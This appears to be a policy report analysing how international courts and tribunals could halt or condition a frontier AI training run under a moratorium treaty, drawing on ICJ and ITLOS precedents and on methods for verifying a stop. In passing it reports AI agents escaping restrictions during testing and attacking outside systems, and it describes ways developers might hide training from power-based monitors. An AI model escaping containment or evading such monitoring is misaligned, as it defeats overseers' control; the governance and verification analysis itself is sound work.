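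A state that ignores an order therefore commits a separate breach, even if it later wins on the main point. In 2017, in Ukraine's case against Russia over Crimea, the court ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. In 2024 the judges found that Russia's ban on the Mejlis had not violated the convention against racial discrimination, but that Russia had violated the order by keeping the ban in place. Likewise, a government that let Run B continue in defiance of a stop order would be in the wrong even if the exemption turned out to be valid.

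### How states have responded to recent orders

The clearest recent evidence comes from the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judgment of 19 November 2026 that held Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The court also examined whether Myanmar had complied with the provisional measures it had ordered in January 2020. According to IIMM's *ICJ*, a summary by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, the court found that Myanmar had violated the order to preserve evidence and prevent its destruction.

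Myanmar had been reporting to the court throughout the almost seven years between the order and the court's finding. Its first report was due after four months and further ones every six months, according to CBS News' 2020 article *U.N. orders Myanmar to prevent Rohingya genocide*. An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *Genocide Against The Rohingya*, counts twelve reports, in which Myanmar claimed among other things that it had preserved the evidence. On the same timetable, the operator of Run B would file its first report when the run was 82% complete. An order about training would therefore need inspectors on site or reports every few days.

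Orders to stop military operations have not worked any better. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia continued. On 24 May 2024, two weeks after South Africa's request, it ordered Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, a city in southern Gaza. The vote was thirteen to two, according to TRT World's *ICJ orders Israel to halt assault on Gaza's Rafah, allow 'unhindered' aid*. An Israeli spokesperson said operations would continue, according to India Today NE's *International Court of Justice orders Israel to halt assault on Gaza's Rafah*.

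A state at war is the least likely to obey, so these cases may make compliance look worse than it would be for industrial projects. Pakistan obeyed in a case much like LaGrand's. In May 2017 the court ordered it not to execute Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian whom a military court had sentenced to death for spying, and Pakistan did not execute him while the case was pending. Pakistan lost little by obeying, because it could keep Jadhav in prison. A government would give up more by pausing a run it considered vital in a race with a rival, though it would have much less reason to refuse if a moratorium really stopped the rival.

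The court cannot enforce its own orders or judgments. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), a state may turn to the UN Security Council if the other side ignores a judgment, but the Council has never used its power to act on such a complaint. Lawyers disagree about whether that power covers provisional measures. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, each have a veto in the Council. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment in favour of Nicaragua. Human Rights Watch also reports that, before the Myanmar judgment, American officials tried to pressure the court's judges over the legal threshold for genocide.

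### Run B before the court

Suppose a rival state asks the court to stop Run B on the day it starts. The court would first need jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general, so the moratorium treaty would have to grant it. Article XI of the MIRI draft sends disputes to the agency's Executive Council, and Miotti's draft leaves the parties to choose their own means of settlement, so neither would give the court jurisdiction. A clause that did so would also have to be broad. Uruguay objected that the 1975 treaty covered the quality of the river but not tourism or house prices, and a developer's government could similarly object that a treaty about training does not cover theft or misuse of the weights.

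The challenger might not have to show that the run harms it directly. Gambia had no direct connection with the crimes in Myanmar, but the court let it sue because all parties to the Genocide Convention have a common interest in compliance with it. States could dispute whether a moratorium creates a similar common interest unless the treaty settled the point. If a moratorium did create one, a small country without an AI industry could ask for the order, and the request would be harder to dismiss as a competitor's manoeuvre.

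The two sides would disagree about whether the challenger's right was plausible. The applicant's government would argue that the treaty provides for exemptions, that the agency granted one, and that the challenger therefore no longer had a right to prevent the run. The challenger would answer that a defective exemption leaves the ban in force. The court would probably listen to a specific argument, such as that a carveout for medical technology cannot have been meant for a run of 500 times the cap. It would be less receptive to a challenger who simply disagreed with the agency's judgement of the risk.

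Finland failed to show urgency, but a challenger to Run B could do so easily, because the run would end after 146 days and the pulp mills judgment took about ten times as long. The applicant could try to copy Denmark by assuring the court, for example, that it would not begin post-training or use the model before a certain date. That would work only if the harm the challenger fears comes from using the model and not from its existence.

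Irreparable prejudice depends on the same question, and the precedents support both sides. The applicant would compare training to building a mill, which causes no pollution until someone operates it. It would add that the developer trains at its own risk and can delete the weights if it loses. The challenger would compare the end of the run to a nuclear test, because copies of the weights, like fallout, may spread beyond the court's reach. It could add that OpenAI's agents have escaped their restrictions during training and testing, before any release, a kind of risk that a half-built mill does not pose.

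The challenger would struggle to win an order on general fears alone. The judges in 2006 wanted evidence about those particular mills, and they would presumably want evidence about this developer's security or what its earlier models could do. The developer or the agency would hold much of that evidence. A challenger that failed at the start could apply again if a checkpoint showed dangerous abilities, just as South Africa obtained the Rafah order after earlier orders had stopped short of a halt. By then the developer would already have the checkpoint, so the second order would protect less than the first could have.

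The court would also have to consider both parties' rights, which Article 41 protects. An order that lasted until judgment could delay Run B for years, and by then its developer would have abandoned the design. Such an order would in effect decide the case, and judges who dislike doing that at the interim stage might refuse it for that reason alone. They would find it easier to grant a halt of a few weeks, followed by a fast judgment like the one the court promised Finland.

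Run A would probably finish before the court could order it to stop. An order as fast as the one on Rafah would arrive about eight days after the run ended. Only the LaGrand order came quickly enough, and the judges could act in a day because the execution date was public and an execution clearly cannot be undone.

The treaty's drafters could settle several of these disputes in advance by giving the court jurisdiction without reservations, allowing any party to bring a case, and providing that finishing a run above a stated size counts as irreparable prejudice whenever the challenger has a plausible case. Judges would then not have to predict what the model will be able to do. The court's orders bind only states, so the treaty would also have to ensure that developers comply. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that a judgment of the International Court of Justice is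 not automatically enforceable in American courts. Each party would therefore need a national law, in force before the first exemption, that requires a company to obey the court's order on the day it arrives.

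## When law of the sea tribunals order a state to stop

The International Court of Justice protects the rights of the states before it. A state that fears a training run because of what the model could do to everyone must therefore present that danger as an injury to its own rights, or to a right it shares with the other parties. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives judges a wider power. Article 290 lets a court or tribunal prescribe provisional measures, until the final decision, to preserve the parties' rights or "to prevent serious harm to the marine environment". A state can ask for an order to protect the sea without presenting the damage as its own loss.

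A moratorium treaty could borrow the clause and replace "the marine environment" with "public safety". A challenger would still have to produce evidence of the danger, which states relying on the clause in law of the sea cases have often failed to do.

### How Article 290 works

Many parties to the convention have never chosen a court for their disputes, so their cases go to arbitrators appointed for each case. Appointing them can take months. Article 290 lets the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a permanent court in Hamburg, order temporary measures in the meantime. As quoted in ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), the article gives the parties two weeks from the request for measures to agree on another court. After that, ITLOS may act if the arbitrators would "prima facie" (at first sight) have jurisdiction and the matter is too urgent to wait for them. Once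 appointed, the arbitrators can modify, revoke or affirm the measures.

A moratorium treaty that sent challenges to arbitrators would need a similar rule, with a wait of a day or two instead of two weeks. Without one, the developer could train freely until the arbitrators were appointed or, if the challenge suspended the exemption, would have to wait until then to train.

Article 290 allows judges to order any measures they consider appropriate in the circumstances. It does not mention irreparable prejudice, which the International Court of Justice requires. In a separate opinion in *Southern Bluefin Tuna*, Judge Laing (1999) argued that appropriateness had replaced irreparability as the main test for such measures. Later judges moved back towards the International Court of Justice's approach. In 2015 a chamber of the tribunal required a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice, as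 well as rights that were at least plausible. According to *Introductory Note*, an overview of the tribunal's decisions that year, this was its first order to use the plausibility test. A state that relies on its rights now faces much the same conditions at the tribunal as at the International Court of Justice, and the only remaining difference is the environmental ground.

### Experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna

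Australia, Japan and New Zealand share the catch of southern bluefin tuna under a 1993 convention. In 1998 Japan began catching more than its agreed share as part of an experiment, which it said would show more reliably how far the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand objected that the experiment could endanger the stock's existence. They began arbitration on 15 July 1999, waited the required two weeks, and went to the tribunal on 30 July.

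All three governments agreed that the stock was at its lowest recorded level, but they disagreed about the science of the experiment. After three days of hearings, in which a fisheries scientist was cross-examined, the judges concluded that they could not settle the scientific disagreement. They still decided that the parties should act with "prudence and caution" and that measures were urgent.

On 27 August, the judges voted 18 to 4 to hold all three countries to their last agreed national quotas, which gave Japan 6,065 tonnes a year. They also voted 20 to 2 to bar further experimental fishing unless the other parties consented or the catch counted against the quota.

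The Southern Bluefin Tuna order is the main authority for a precautionary reading of provisional measures, under which judges may order a halt while the danger is still uncertain. Australia and New Zealand asked the tribunal to apply the "precautionary principle". The judges avoided the term in their order, but Judge Treves wrote in a separate opinion that a precautionary approach was inherent in the notion of provisional measures. A state that objects to a training run because nobody can predict what the model will be able to do would quote him.

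The applicant's government could reply that both sides in the tuna case agreed the fish were in trouble, and disputed only whether Japan's experiment would make things worse. The challenger's best answer is that the parties to a moratorium also agreed on a danger when they banned training above the cap. But an exemption records the agency's judgement that one run is safe enough. The precautionary argument therefore depends on how thoroughly the agency examined that run, and is strongest where its evidence was thin.

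Some applicants may claim that only a large run can show whether models of that size are dangerous, just as Japan claimed that only more fishing could show whether the tuna were recovering. The tribunal allowed Japan's experiment but required the catch to count against its existing quota. A tribunal couldn't impose the same condition under a moratorium that caps each run separately, because there would be no quota to count the run against. If the treaty gave each state a yearly allowance of FLOP, a tribunal could let the experimental run start and deduct it from the allowance.

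Deducting past activity from a quota would not work as well for training as it did for fish. Japan had promised at the hearing to end its 1999 programme by 31 August, four days after the order, so the order came too late to stop that year's fishing. To make up for this, the judges counted the experimental catch against Japan's quotas for 1999 and 2000. A tuna left in the sea in 2000 more or less replaces one caught in 1999, but a developer that gives up a run next year still has the model it trained this year.

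On 4 August 2000 the arbitrators decided by four votes to one that they had no jurisdiction, because the 1993 convention left the parties to settle such disputes by agreement. They revoked the tribunal's measures the same day, but said the parties could not disregard the effects those measures had already had. Japan had by then been under binding limits for 343 days in a case that its opponents had no right to bring, and Article 290 did not entitle it to compensation.

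A stay of 343 days would cost the developer of Run B up to $2.1 billion if the chips stood idle, more than twice the price of the run. The tribunal only had to find that, at first sight, the arbitrators would have jurisdiction, which is easy to get wrong in four weeks. A drafter can reduce the risk by writing a very clear jurisdiction clause and requiring the final body to rule on its jurisdiction within a few weeks of taking office.

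Nobody checked the limits very well either. In 2006, reviews for the three countries' fisheries commission suggested that Japanese vessels had far exceeded their quota for many years. Japan admitted to a much smaller excess but accepted a cut of about half in its quota. If the reviews were right, the vessels were probably breaking the tribunal's limits while the order was in force. Inspectors could check a FLOP limit in a data centre more easily than anyone could check catches across the southern oceans.

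### A nuclear fuel plant and new land off Singapore

The *MOX Plant* case of 2001 resembles the Monday example in form, because one state asked judges to suspend a permit that another state had given to a company on its own territory. That October, the British government authorised a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland argued that Britain had not properly assessed the effects on the sea, and that some consequences would be irreversible once plutonium entered the plant. On 9 November it asked the tribunal to suspend the authorisation. The plant was due to start on about 20 December.

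On 3 December the tribunal declined to suspend it. The judges did not think the situation was urgent enough to require a suspension in the short time before the arbitrators could take over, and Britain had assured them that the new plant would cause no extra shipments of radioactive material before October 2002. They ordered the two governments to exchange information, monitor the risks and work out measures to prevent pollution.

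The tribunal asked only whether serious harm would occur before the arbitrators were ready, a test that would favor the developer of Run B. If appointing the arbitrators took ten weeks, the run would be almost half complete by then. Judges could still find that nothing irreversible was about to happen, because there would be no finished model. Meanwhile, the developer would have performed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 240 times the MIRI draft's cap.

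No one ruled on whether Britain had authorised the plant lawfully. The arbitrators suspended the case in 2003 because it raised questions of European law. In 2006 the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken that law by taking the dispute to arbitration, and Ireland withdrew its claim. The plant operated throughout, though it never produced much fuel, and its owner closed it in 2011.

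The *Land Reclamation* case of 2003 ended better for the challenger, although the tribunal again did not stop the work. Singapore was building new land in the Straits of Johor, which separate it from Malaysia. Malaysia asked for a halt because it feared the works would alter the currents and damage its coast. The tribunal told the two governments to appoint independent experts to study the effects within a year. Until then Singapore could continue, but not in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment.

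Singapore had also promised to take no irreversible step in building a stone wall around the most disputed area until the study was complete. The study led to a 2005 settlement, under which Singapore changed its design and compensated Malaysian fishermen.

The arrangement worked partly because land reclamation takes years, so the experts could finish in time to affect the design. In contrast, a one-year study of Run B would end seven months after the run. Both sides could also identify a single irreversible step and postpone it, which helped. A developer could similarly postpone post-training with tools, but pre-training has no such step, because each day of it brings the weights closer to completion.

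### Oil wells between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire

The closest precedent for a run already under way is an oil dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, neighbours on the West African coast that had never settled their boundary at sea. Ghana had licensed oil companies to work in an area both countries claimed. The largest project there was TEN, a group of three fields operated by the British company Tullow Oil. In December 2014 the two governments agreed to submit the dispute to a special five-judge chamber of the tribunal. The chamber would also decide the merits, so it did not have to consider jurisdiction or what arbitrators might do later.

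Côte d'Ivoire asked for provisional measures on 27 February 2015. According to ITLOS's *Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures* (2015), it wanted Ghana to suspend all oil exploration and production in the disputed area, grant no new permits there, and prevent information about the seabed from being used against Côte d'Ivoire. It also asked for protection of the seabed and the water above it, and for a general ban on unilateral acts that might prejudice its rights or aggravate the dispute. The chamber heard both sides at the end of March and gave its order on 25 April, 57 days after the request.

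The environmental argument failed because Côte d'Ivoire had not produced enough evidence that Ghana's activities created an imminent risk of serious harm to the sea. The chamber expressed great concern about such harm in general and repeated the phrase "prudence and caution" from the tuna case, but it did not treat uncertainty as a reason to stop the work. Together, the two orders suggest that judges will act on an uncertain danger when all sides accept that something is already wrong, but not on a general fear alone.

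The argument from rights succeeded. Côte d'Ivoire had a plausible claim to the area. If Ghana lost, it could pay compensation, but no payment would undo the permanent changes that drilling would make to the seabed and subsoil. The chamber therefore found a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice. If it had considered nothing else, it would logically have ordered a complete halt.

The judges did not order a full suspension, because they also considered what it would do to Ghana. Suspending work on wells where drilling had already taken place would have caused Ghana and the oil companies considerable financial loss, and the abandoned equipment would have deteriorated and endangered the sea. The judges concluded that a full suspension would put an undue burden on Ghana and might cause the damage that Article 290 is supposed to prevent.

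The judges unanimously ordered Ghana to ensure that no new drilling took place in the disputed area and to monitor all activity there continuously. Ghana also had to prevent any non-public information from past, present or future exploration from being used to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment. Work on the existing wells could continue.

Both sides could claim a success. Energy Voice's *Ghana blocked from drilling new oil wells in disputed area* led with the ban, while Tullow emphasised that the chamber had rejected a full suspension, in a statement published in Euro-Petrole's *Ghana and Côte d’Ivoire Maritime Boundary Arbitration Update* (2015). The company said that TEN was more than 55% complete and that it had already drilled all ten wells it needed to start production. The ban on new drilling therefore had almost no effect on the project's first stage.

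Thomas Mensah, the judge Ghana had appointed, had presided over the tribunal in the tuna case. In a separate opinion, quoted in The Business Analyst's *…As Côte d'Ivoire fails to Halt Next Project* (2015), he approved of the order partly because it considered Ghana's claim that it had worked in the disputed waters for years with Côte d'Ivoire's full knowledge and acquiescence. That reason would rarely apply to a training run, because a rival state can hardly acquiesce in a run that the agency keeps confidential.

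The chamber gave judgment on 23 September 2017 (ITLOS, *Dispute Concerning Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary between Ghana and Côte d’Ivoire*, 2024). It rejected Ghana's argument that years of oil activity had established an agreed boundary, but it drew a line close to the one Ghana wanted, and the TEN fields remained on Ghana's side. It also dismissed Côte d'Ivoire's claim that Ghana had violated the 2015 order.

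For 29 months, the order had restrained the state that turned out to be largely in the right. A complete halt would have been much worse for Ghana. Tullow produced its first oil from TEN in August 2016, more than a year before the judgment. Under a complete halt, it would not have resumed the unfinished work until the end of 2017 at the earliest. By stopping only the new drilling, the judges limited the harm their interim decision could do if it turned out to be wrong. If Côte d'Ivoire had won, it would have been left with ten unwanted wells in its seabed, but no additional ones.

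The judgment was less helpful to challengers on damages. The chamber held that a state that works in a disputed area before the judgment does not violate its neighbour's rights if both claimed the area in good faith, even if the neighbour later wins it. This is much more lenient than the warning that Uruguay would bear all risks if it kept building its pulp mills. Unless the treaty itself required the developer to give up the weights, the developer's government could argue by analogy that nobody may penalise a run carried out under an arguable exemption.

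### Work already begun and work not yet begun

The four orders came faster than the International Court of Justice's rulings on the Danish bridge and the pulp mills, but they would have been too late to stop a short training run. The times in the table start when the tribunal received the request, so they exclude the two-week wait before it.

| Case | Days from request to order | Run B by then | From the order to the end of the case |
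|---|---|---|---|
| *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999) | 28 | 19% | 343 days |
| *MOX Plant* (2001) | 24 | 16% | About six and a half years |
| *Land Reclamation* (2003) | 33 | 23% | About a year and a half, to the settlement |
| *Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* (2015) | 57 | 39% | 882 days |

By day 57 the developer of Run B would be in Tullow's position, with much of the money spent and much of the work done. Its government would ask for the same treatment, so that the developer could finish the run but not start a new one. Such an order would do very little for the challenger. Once Tullow had drilled a well, it had done most of the lasting damage to the seabed, and connecting the well to a ship later added little. In training, the damage would come in the remaining days. On day 57 the model would have received about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over half of what Grok 3 took, and by day 102 it would have overtaken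 Grok 3.

A tribunal could draw the line between completed and uncompleted stages instead. A finished pre-training run would correspond to the drilled well, and post-training to the new one. The developer could keep the weights but not develop them further. For a run in the middle of pre-training, the tribunal could set a FLOP total at which the developer must pause, such as the total used to train a model already in wide use. Training compute is only a rough guide to ability, but inspectors can easily check a fixed total.

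The distinction also encourages companies to start early. If Tullow had drilled three wells by February 2015 instead of ten, the ban would have delayed its first oil by more than two years. A developer that expected a complaint would have the same reason to start training on the evening of the vote. The treaty could remove this incentive by treating as "new" anything the developer begins after it learns of the challenge, or after a standstill would have ended. The drafter should also settle whether a restart on twice as many chips counts as a new run.

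### Cost and information

The 2015 order is useful to an applicant because the judges accepted the operator's financial loss as a reason not to stop work, even after finding that Côte d'Ivoire might suffer irreparable prejudice. The developer of Run B could cite the $168 million that 28 idle days might cost it. But the chamber also relied on the risk that oil equipment left unattended at sea could leak, whereas a paused training run endangers nobody. It is unclear whether the judges would have refused the halt on financial grounds alone.

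The chamber gave the challenger more protection for information than the International Court of Justice had given Greece in the *Aegean Sea* case. It ordered that, until the judgment, Ghana protect what it learned about the seabed. The order exempted information that was already public, presumably because it could not be made secret again.

A tribunal could likewise order a developer not to publish or sell what it learned during a challenged run, and not to use the model's output to train other models. Côte d'Ivoire wanted to protect knowledge that might belong to it, whereas a rival state, which has no claim to the developer's methods, would be asking the tribunal to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. The developer would have few grounds for objecting, because secrecy does it little harm and it usually wants to keep its methods from competitors anyway.

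The chamber let Ghana gather information and banned only harmful uses of it. Compliance would be hard to check because harmful use is difficult to prove. Ghana's officials could not forget what they knew about the oil when they negotiated with their neighbour, just as engineers cannot forget a training method.

### A well stays where it is

All four disputes were about activity in a known place. If Côte d'Ivoire had won, Tullow's wells would have been on its side of the line, and it could have closed them, taxed them or licensed another company to use them, wherever the operator had its office. A judgment about an AI model could not settle control of every copy as clearly.

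The chamber could therefore be lenient. It left the monitoring to Ghana, and an outsider could have spotted a new drilling ship in a satellite picture. Satellite pictures would not show a file being copied inside a data centre, so a tribunal could not leave the monitoring to the developer's government.

The Sellafield plant is perhaps a better comparison in this respect, because radioactive discharges, like stolen model weights, can spread beyond a court's reach. The tribunal still let the plant open, since it expected little harm in the weeks before the arbitrators took over. A challenger who made this comparison would have to show that somebody was likely to steal the weights before the ruling.

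## Letting the run continue under conditions

A reviewing body can impose conditions on a run instead of stopping it or letting it proceed freely. In the dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, the judges banned new drilling but let work on the existing wells continue, and a tribunal could restrict a training run in a similar way. At least five conditions are possible. The strictest allows the developer only to prepare for training. The next two let it train either up to a stated number of FLOP or for as long as each checkpoint passes a set of tests. The two most lenient let it finish the run, after which the weights are either sealed or left with the developer on condition that nobody uses or releases the model.

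The table shows the state each run would be in after 21 days under each condition, 21 days being the time the *Saiga* judgment took. The costs assume that the chips stand idle whenever the order prevents the developer from training.

| Condition | Run A on day 21 | Run B on day 21 | Idle chips, Run A | Idle chips, Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Not begun | Not begun | $12.6 million | $126 million |
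| Preparation only | Not begun | Not begun | Up to $12.6 million | Up to $126 million |
| Training up to 10²⁴ FLOP | 50% complete | 0.2% complete | $10.9 million | $124 million |
| Tests every 10²⁵ FLOP, without pauses | Finished before any test was due | 14% complete, 7 tests due | None | None |
| Training to the end, weights sealed | Finished and sealed since day 6 | 14% complete | None | None |
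| Completion, no use or release | Finished, weights with the developer | 14% complete | None | None |

For Run B, the two most lenient conditions have no effect before day 146 unless they cover the checkpoints. They should cover them, because a checkpoint from day 30 would already have been trained with twice as much computation as Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

### Preparation only

Under this condition, the developer may clean its data, test its code and run experiments below the reporting threshold, but may not start the run. This gives the challenger nearly everything a full stop would, because no run above the cap produces weights. The applicant still pays for idle chips, but its engineers can work. Anthropic used part of its delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on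 AI*. An applicant that did the same during a stay would also weaken the challenger's argument that somebody may steal the weights.

A delay of this kind may set a large laboratory back by less than the length of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of postponing pre-training by six weeks while other research continues. Dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two or three days later, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. A challenger could cite this estimate to argue that a stay would do the applicant little harm, but by the same estimate a stay would do little to slow a rival down. The estimate would not apply to a hospital consortium that has no other research to continue.

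The developer could get around the condition by splitting the run into pieces. The MIRI draft allows each experiment below 10²² FLOP, but 200 of them, each starting from the weights the last one produced, add up to Run A. An inspector has to check both the size of each experiment and where its starting weights came from. The order can help by defining a run to include all training that descends from the same weights.

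### Training up to a stated size

A tribunal could let the developer continue until the run has used as much computation as it took to train a model that anyone can already download, such as gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). The partial model would add little to existing danger, at least early in a moratorium.

Run B would reach this cap after 35 hours. If the ruling came on day 21, the idle chips would cost about $117 million, compared with $126 million under a full stop. The developer would gain little apart from learning that its cluster and code work at full scale. Run A would finish without reaching the cap, which would affect it only if set below 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap at the moratorium's threshold would stop Run A on the third day, leaving a half-trained model of little use to anybody.

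The easiest way around a cap is to continue the training under another name. The developer could stop pre-training at the permitted total, then put the checkpoint through reinforcement learning and call it a product test. The model might then become considerably more capable than the tribunal intended. The order should cover any training that starts from the run's checkpoints or uses their output, whatever the developer calls it.

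### Tests at each checkpoint

A more flexible order lets the run continue as long as evaluators find nothing alarming in the checkpoints. The MIRI draft's power to pause a run after monitoring works like this, though the draft sets no interval between checks. This helps both sides, because they could argue from the evaluators' findings as well as from forecasts of what the model might become able to do.

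If evaluators tested Run B after every 10²⁵ FLOP, a test would be due about every three days. Pausing the run for a day each time to wait for the results would add 49 days and $294 million, a third of the price of the computing. If the run continued during the tests, it would perform 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each day, more than the whole of Run A. A reasonable compromise is to let training continue but stop it automatically if the evaluators have not cleared one checkpoint by the time the next is due. The model could then never be more than two intervals ahead of the last cleared checkpoint.

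Testing Run B each time its total FLOP doubles, from 10²⁴ FLOP onwards, would take only nine tests. The last would fall on day 75, leaving no test in the final 71 days of training, nearly half the run.

A dangerous capability could still appear between two checkpoints, or the evaluators could miss one in a checkpoint. Brief post-training might bring out abilities that the raw checkpoint did not show. To find out, the evaluators would have to post-train a copy, which takes time and creates a more capable model than the run had yet produced. They would also need a secure place to test it, because agents can attack outside systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

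Evaluators also disagree on what counts as alarming. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block training, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research than block models that reach a capability threshold. A tribunal has the same reason to prefer a FLOP cap, which it can at least define without judging a model's abilities.

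### Training to the end with the weights sealed

Under a seal, the developer may complete pre-training, but nobody may open, copy or run the model until the ruling. The developer therefore cannot post-train it, use it for research or sell access to it. If the challenge succeeds, the tribunal can order the model deleted, but as the FTC's cases showed, it may not be able to confirm that no hidden copies remain. A seal also does not protect the challenger against theft of the model or undo what the engineers learned from the run.

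For Run A, a seal burdens the developer very little. The chips are free for other work from day 6. If the tribunal upheld the exemption on day 21, the developer could start post-training that day, but after a full stop it would still have six days of pre-training to do first.

The developer can easily seal the finished weights by encrypting them with a key that works only if the developer and the agency each supply half. But somebody could copy the weights before then, because they are in the chips' memory throughout the run and the engineers save a checkpoint every hour or so. The inspectors therefore have to control what leaves the cluster from the first day.

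*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for this. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data that passes. The auditor would receive only the fingerprints, so the developer's secrets would stay private. Later the auditor could demand the original data for any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. The device would also remove hidden channels, such as messages coded in the timing of data packets. An auditor who checked 3,200 randomly chosen records would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that had falsified one record in a thousand.

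The design alone would not stop a file from leaving. If the developer sent the weights out under a false description, the auditor would find out too late to get them back. But a sealed cluster has little need to send out much data, so the inspectors could also limit the volume. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification rather than a working device, and estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team. They also assume that somebody monitors the building.

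### Finishing the run but not using the model

The lightest condition lets the developer complete training and keep the weights, provided it does not use the model internally or release it. The developer loses only the time between completion and the ruling. The condition protects the challenger against most of what the model could do, but it depends on the developer's honesty, because a test or a small internal project leaves few traces and the weights may already be on many servers.

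Anthropic's rules of November 2026 are the nearest working example. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research towards future models. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that do the same. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The company may lengthen the period, and has separately delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

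Amodei proposed that the law go further and impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which no developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The government could also use a defined administrative process, meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, to block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

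The rule is much narrower than a hold during a challenge would have to be. It lets a new model write software, advise customers or search for security flaws from the first day, because none of these uses improves a successor. During a challenge, a tribunal would have to ban all use of the model until it ruled, except for tests it had listed in advance.

The blog Tech Trenches criticised Anthropic for defining and enforcing its own exemption. The company decides which work counts as safety research and which as capability research, although the same experiment can often serve both. According to the blog, the essay suggests that an evaluator could judge where the line falls, but does not provide for anyone to check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model. Amodei makes a similar point in arguing for a law, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies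 as a complete solution".

Amodei says that independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees have begun work at Anthropic, and he wants the law to require them at every frontier developer. Such an evaluator could check a log of the jobs that used the model. An order to hold a challenged model should therefore require that log and name the person who will read it.

Tech Trenches also compared the essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, as Politico reported in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Few challengers could prove such a risk from a model that does not exist yet. The blog added that a waiting period burdens a small laboratory more than a company that has just raised $81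 billion.

Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough. He assumed that the 60 to 90 day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model. On those assumptions, he estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If the leading developer kept to the 14-day rule throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. He stressed that the estimates are very uncertain. They also measure how far a rule slows the whole field, whereas a tribunal would be considering a hold on one model that only has to last until the ruling.

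Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how to use the time. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as expecting this to be possible largely without international coordination. Lifland believes making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

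### How an inspector would verify a stop or a cap

The surest way to verify that a training run has stopped is to cut power to the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat this as the fallback when other checks leave doubt. Inspectors would switch off the chips and check continuously that they stay off, which is feasible today because a data centre's chips usually share one power supply. This is also the most expensive check for the developer, which cannot earn anything from chips that are off. If the developer wants to serve customers during a stay, inspectors need a way to tell that work from the forbidden run.

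During AI training, a data centre's electricity use rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between heavy computing and exchanging results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that measures a whole facility's power at least twice a second. It detected at least 96% of the training runs whose operators made no effort to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step substantially reduced detection. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs over a whole day. In small experiments, this variation also required 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

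These results come from simulated electricity data, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the alarm. The simulated data centre ran eight small training jobs in the background, which together used a tenth of the power. A developer whose run was stayed might fill its cluster with approved smaller runs to reduce its losses. The meter would then detect training all day and could not show whether any of it was the stayed run.

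A finer check, proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compares each chip's activity with a recording of its permitted work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip with a clamp-on current probe. He recorded the chip while it was idle or answering users' requests, and trained a detector to flag anything that looked different. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between permitted tasks, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

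Inspectors could not yet rely on it. Kimpson used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. If one false alarm in 8.8 hours were typical, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day, though inspectors might ignore alarms that did not appear on many chips at once. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which is a reason to investigate but not proof of a breach.

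The recording is the method's weak point. When Kimpson let training make up 5% of the samples that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to watch the recording being made and later test the detector with training they had started themselves. Recordings from a single day matched other days poorly, so the preparation takes several days, and for Run A somebody would have to do it before the exemption took effect.

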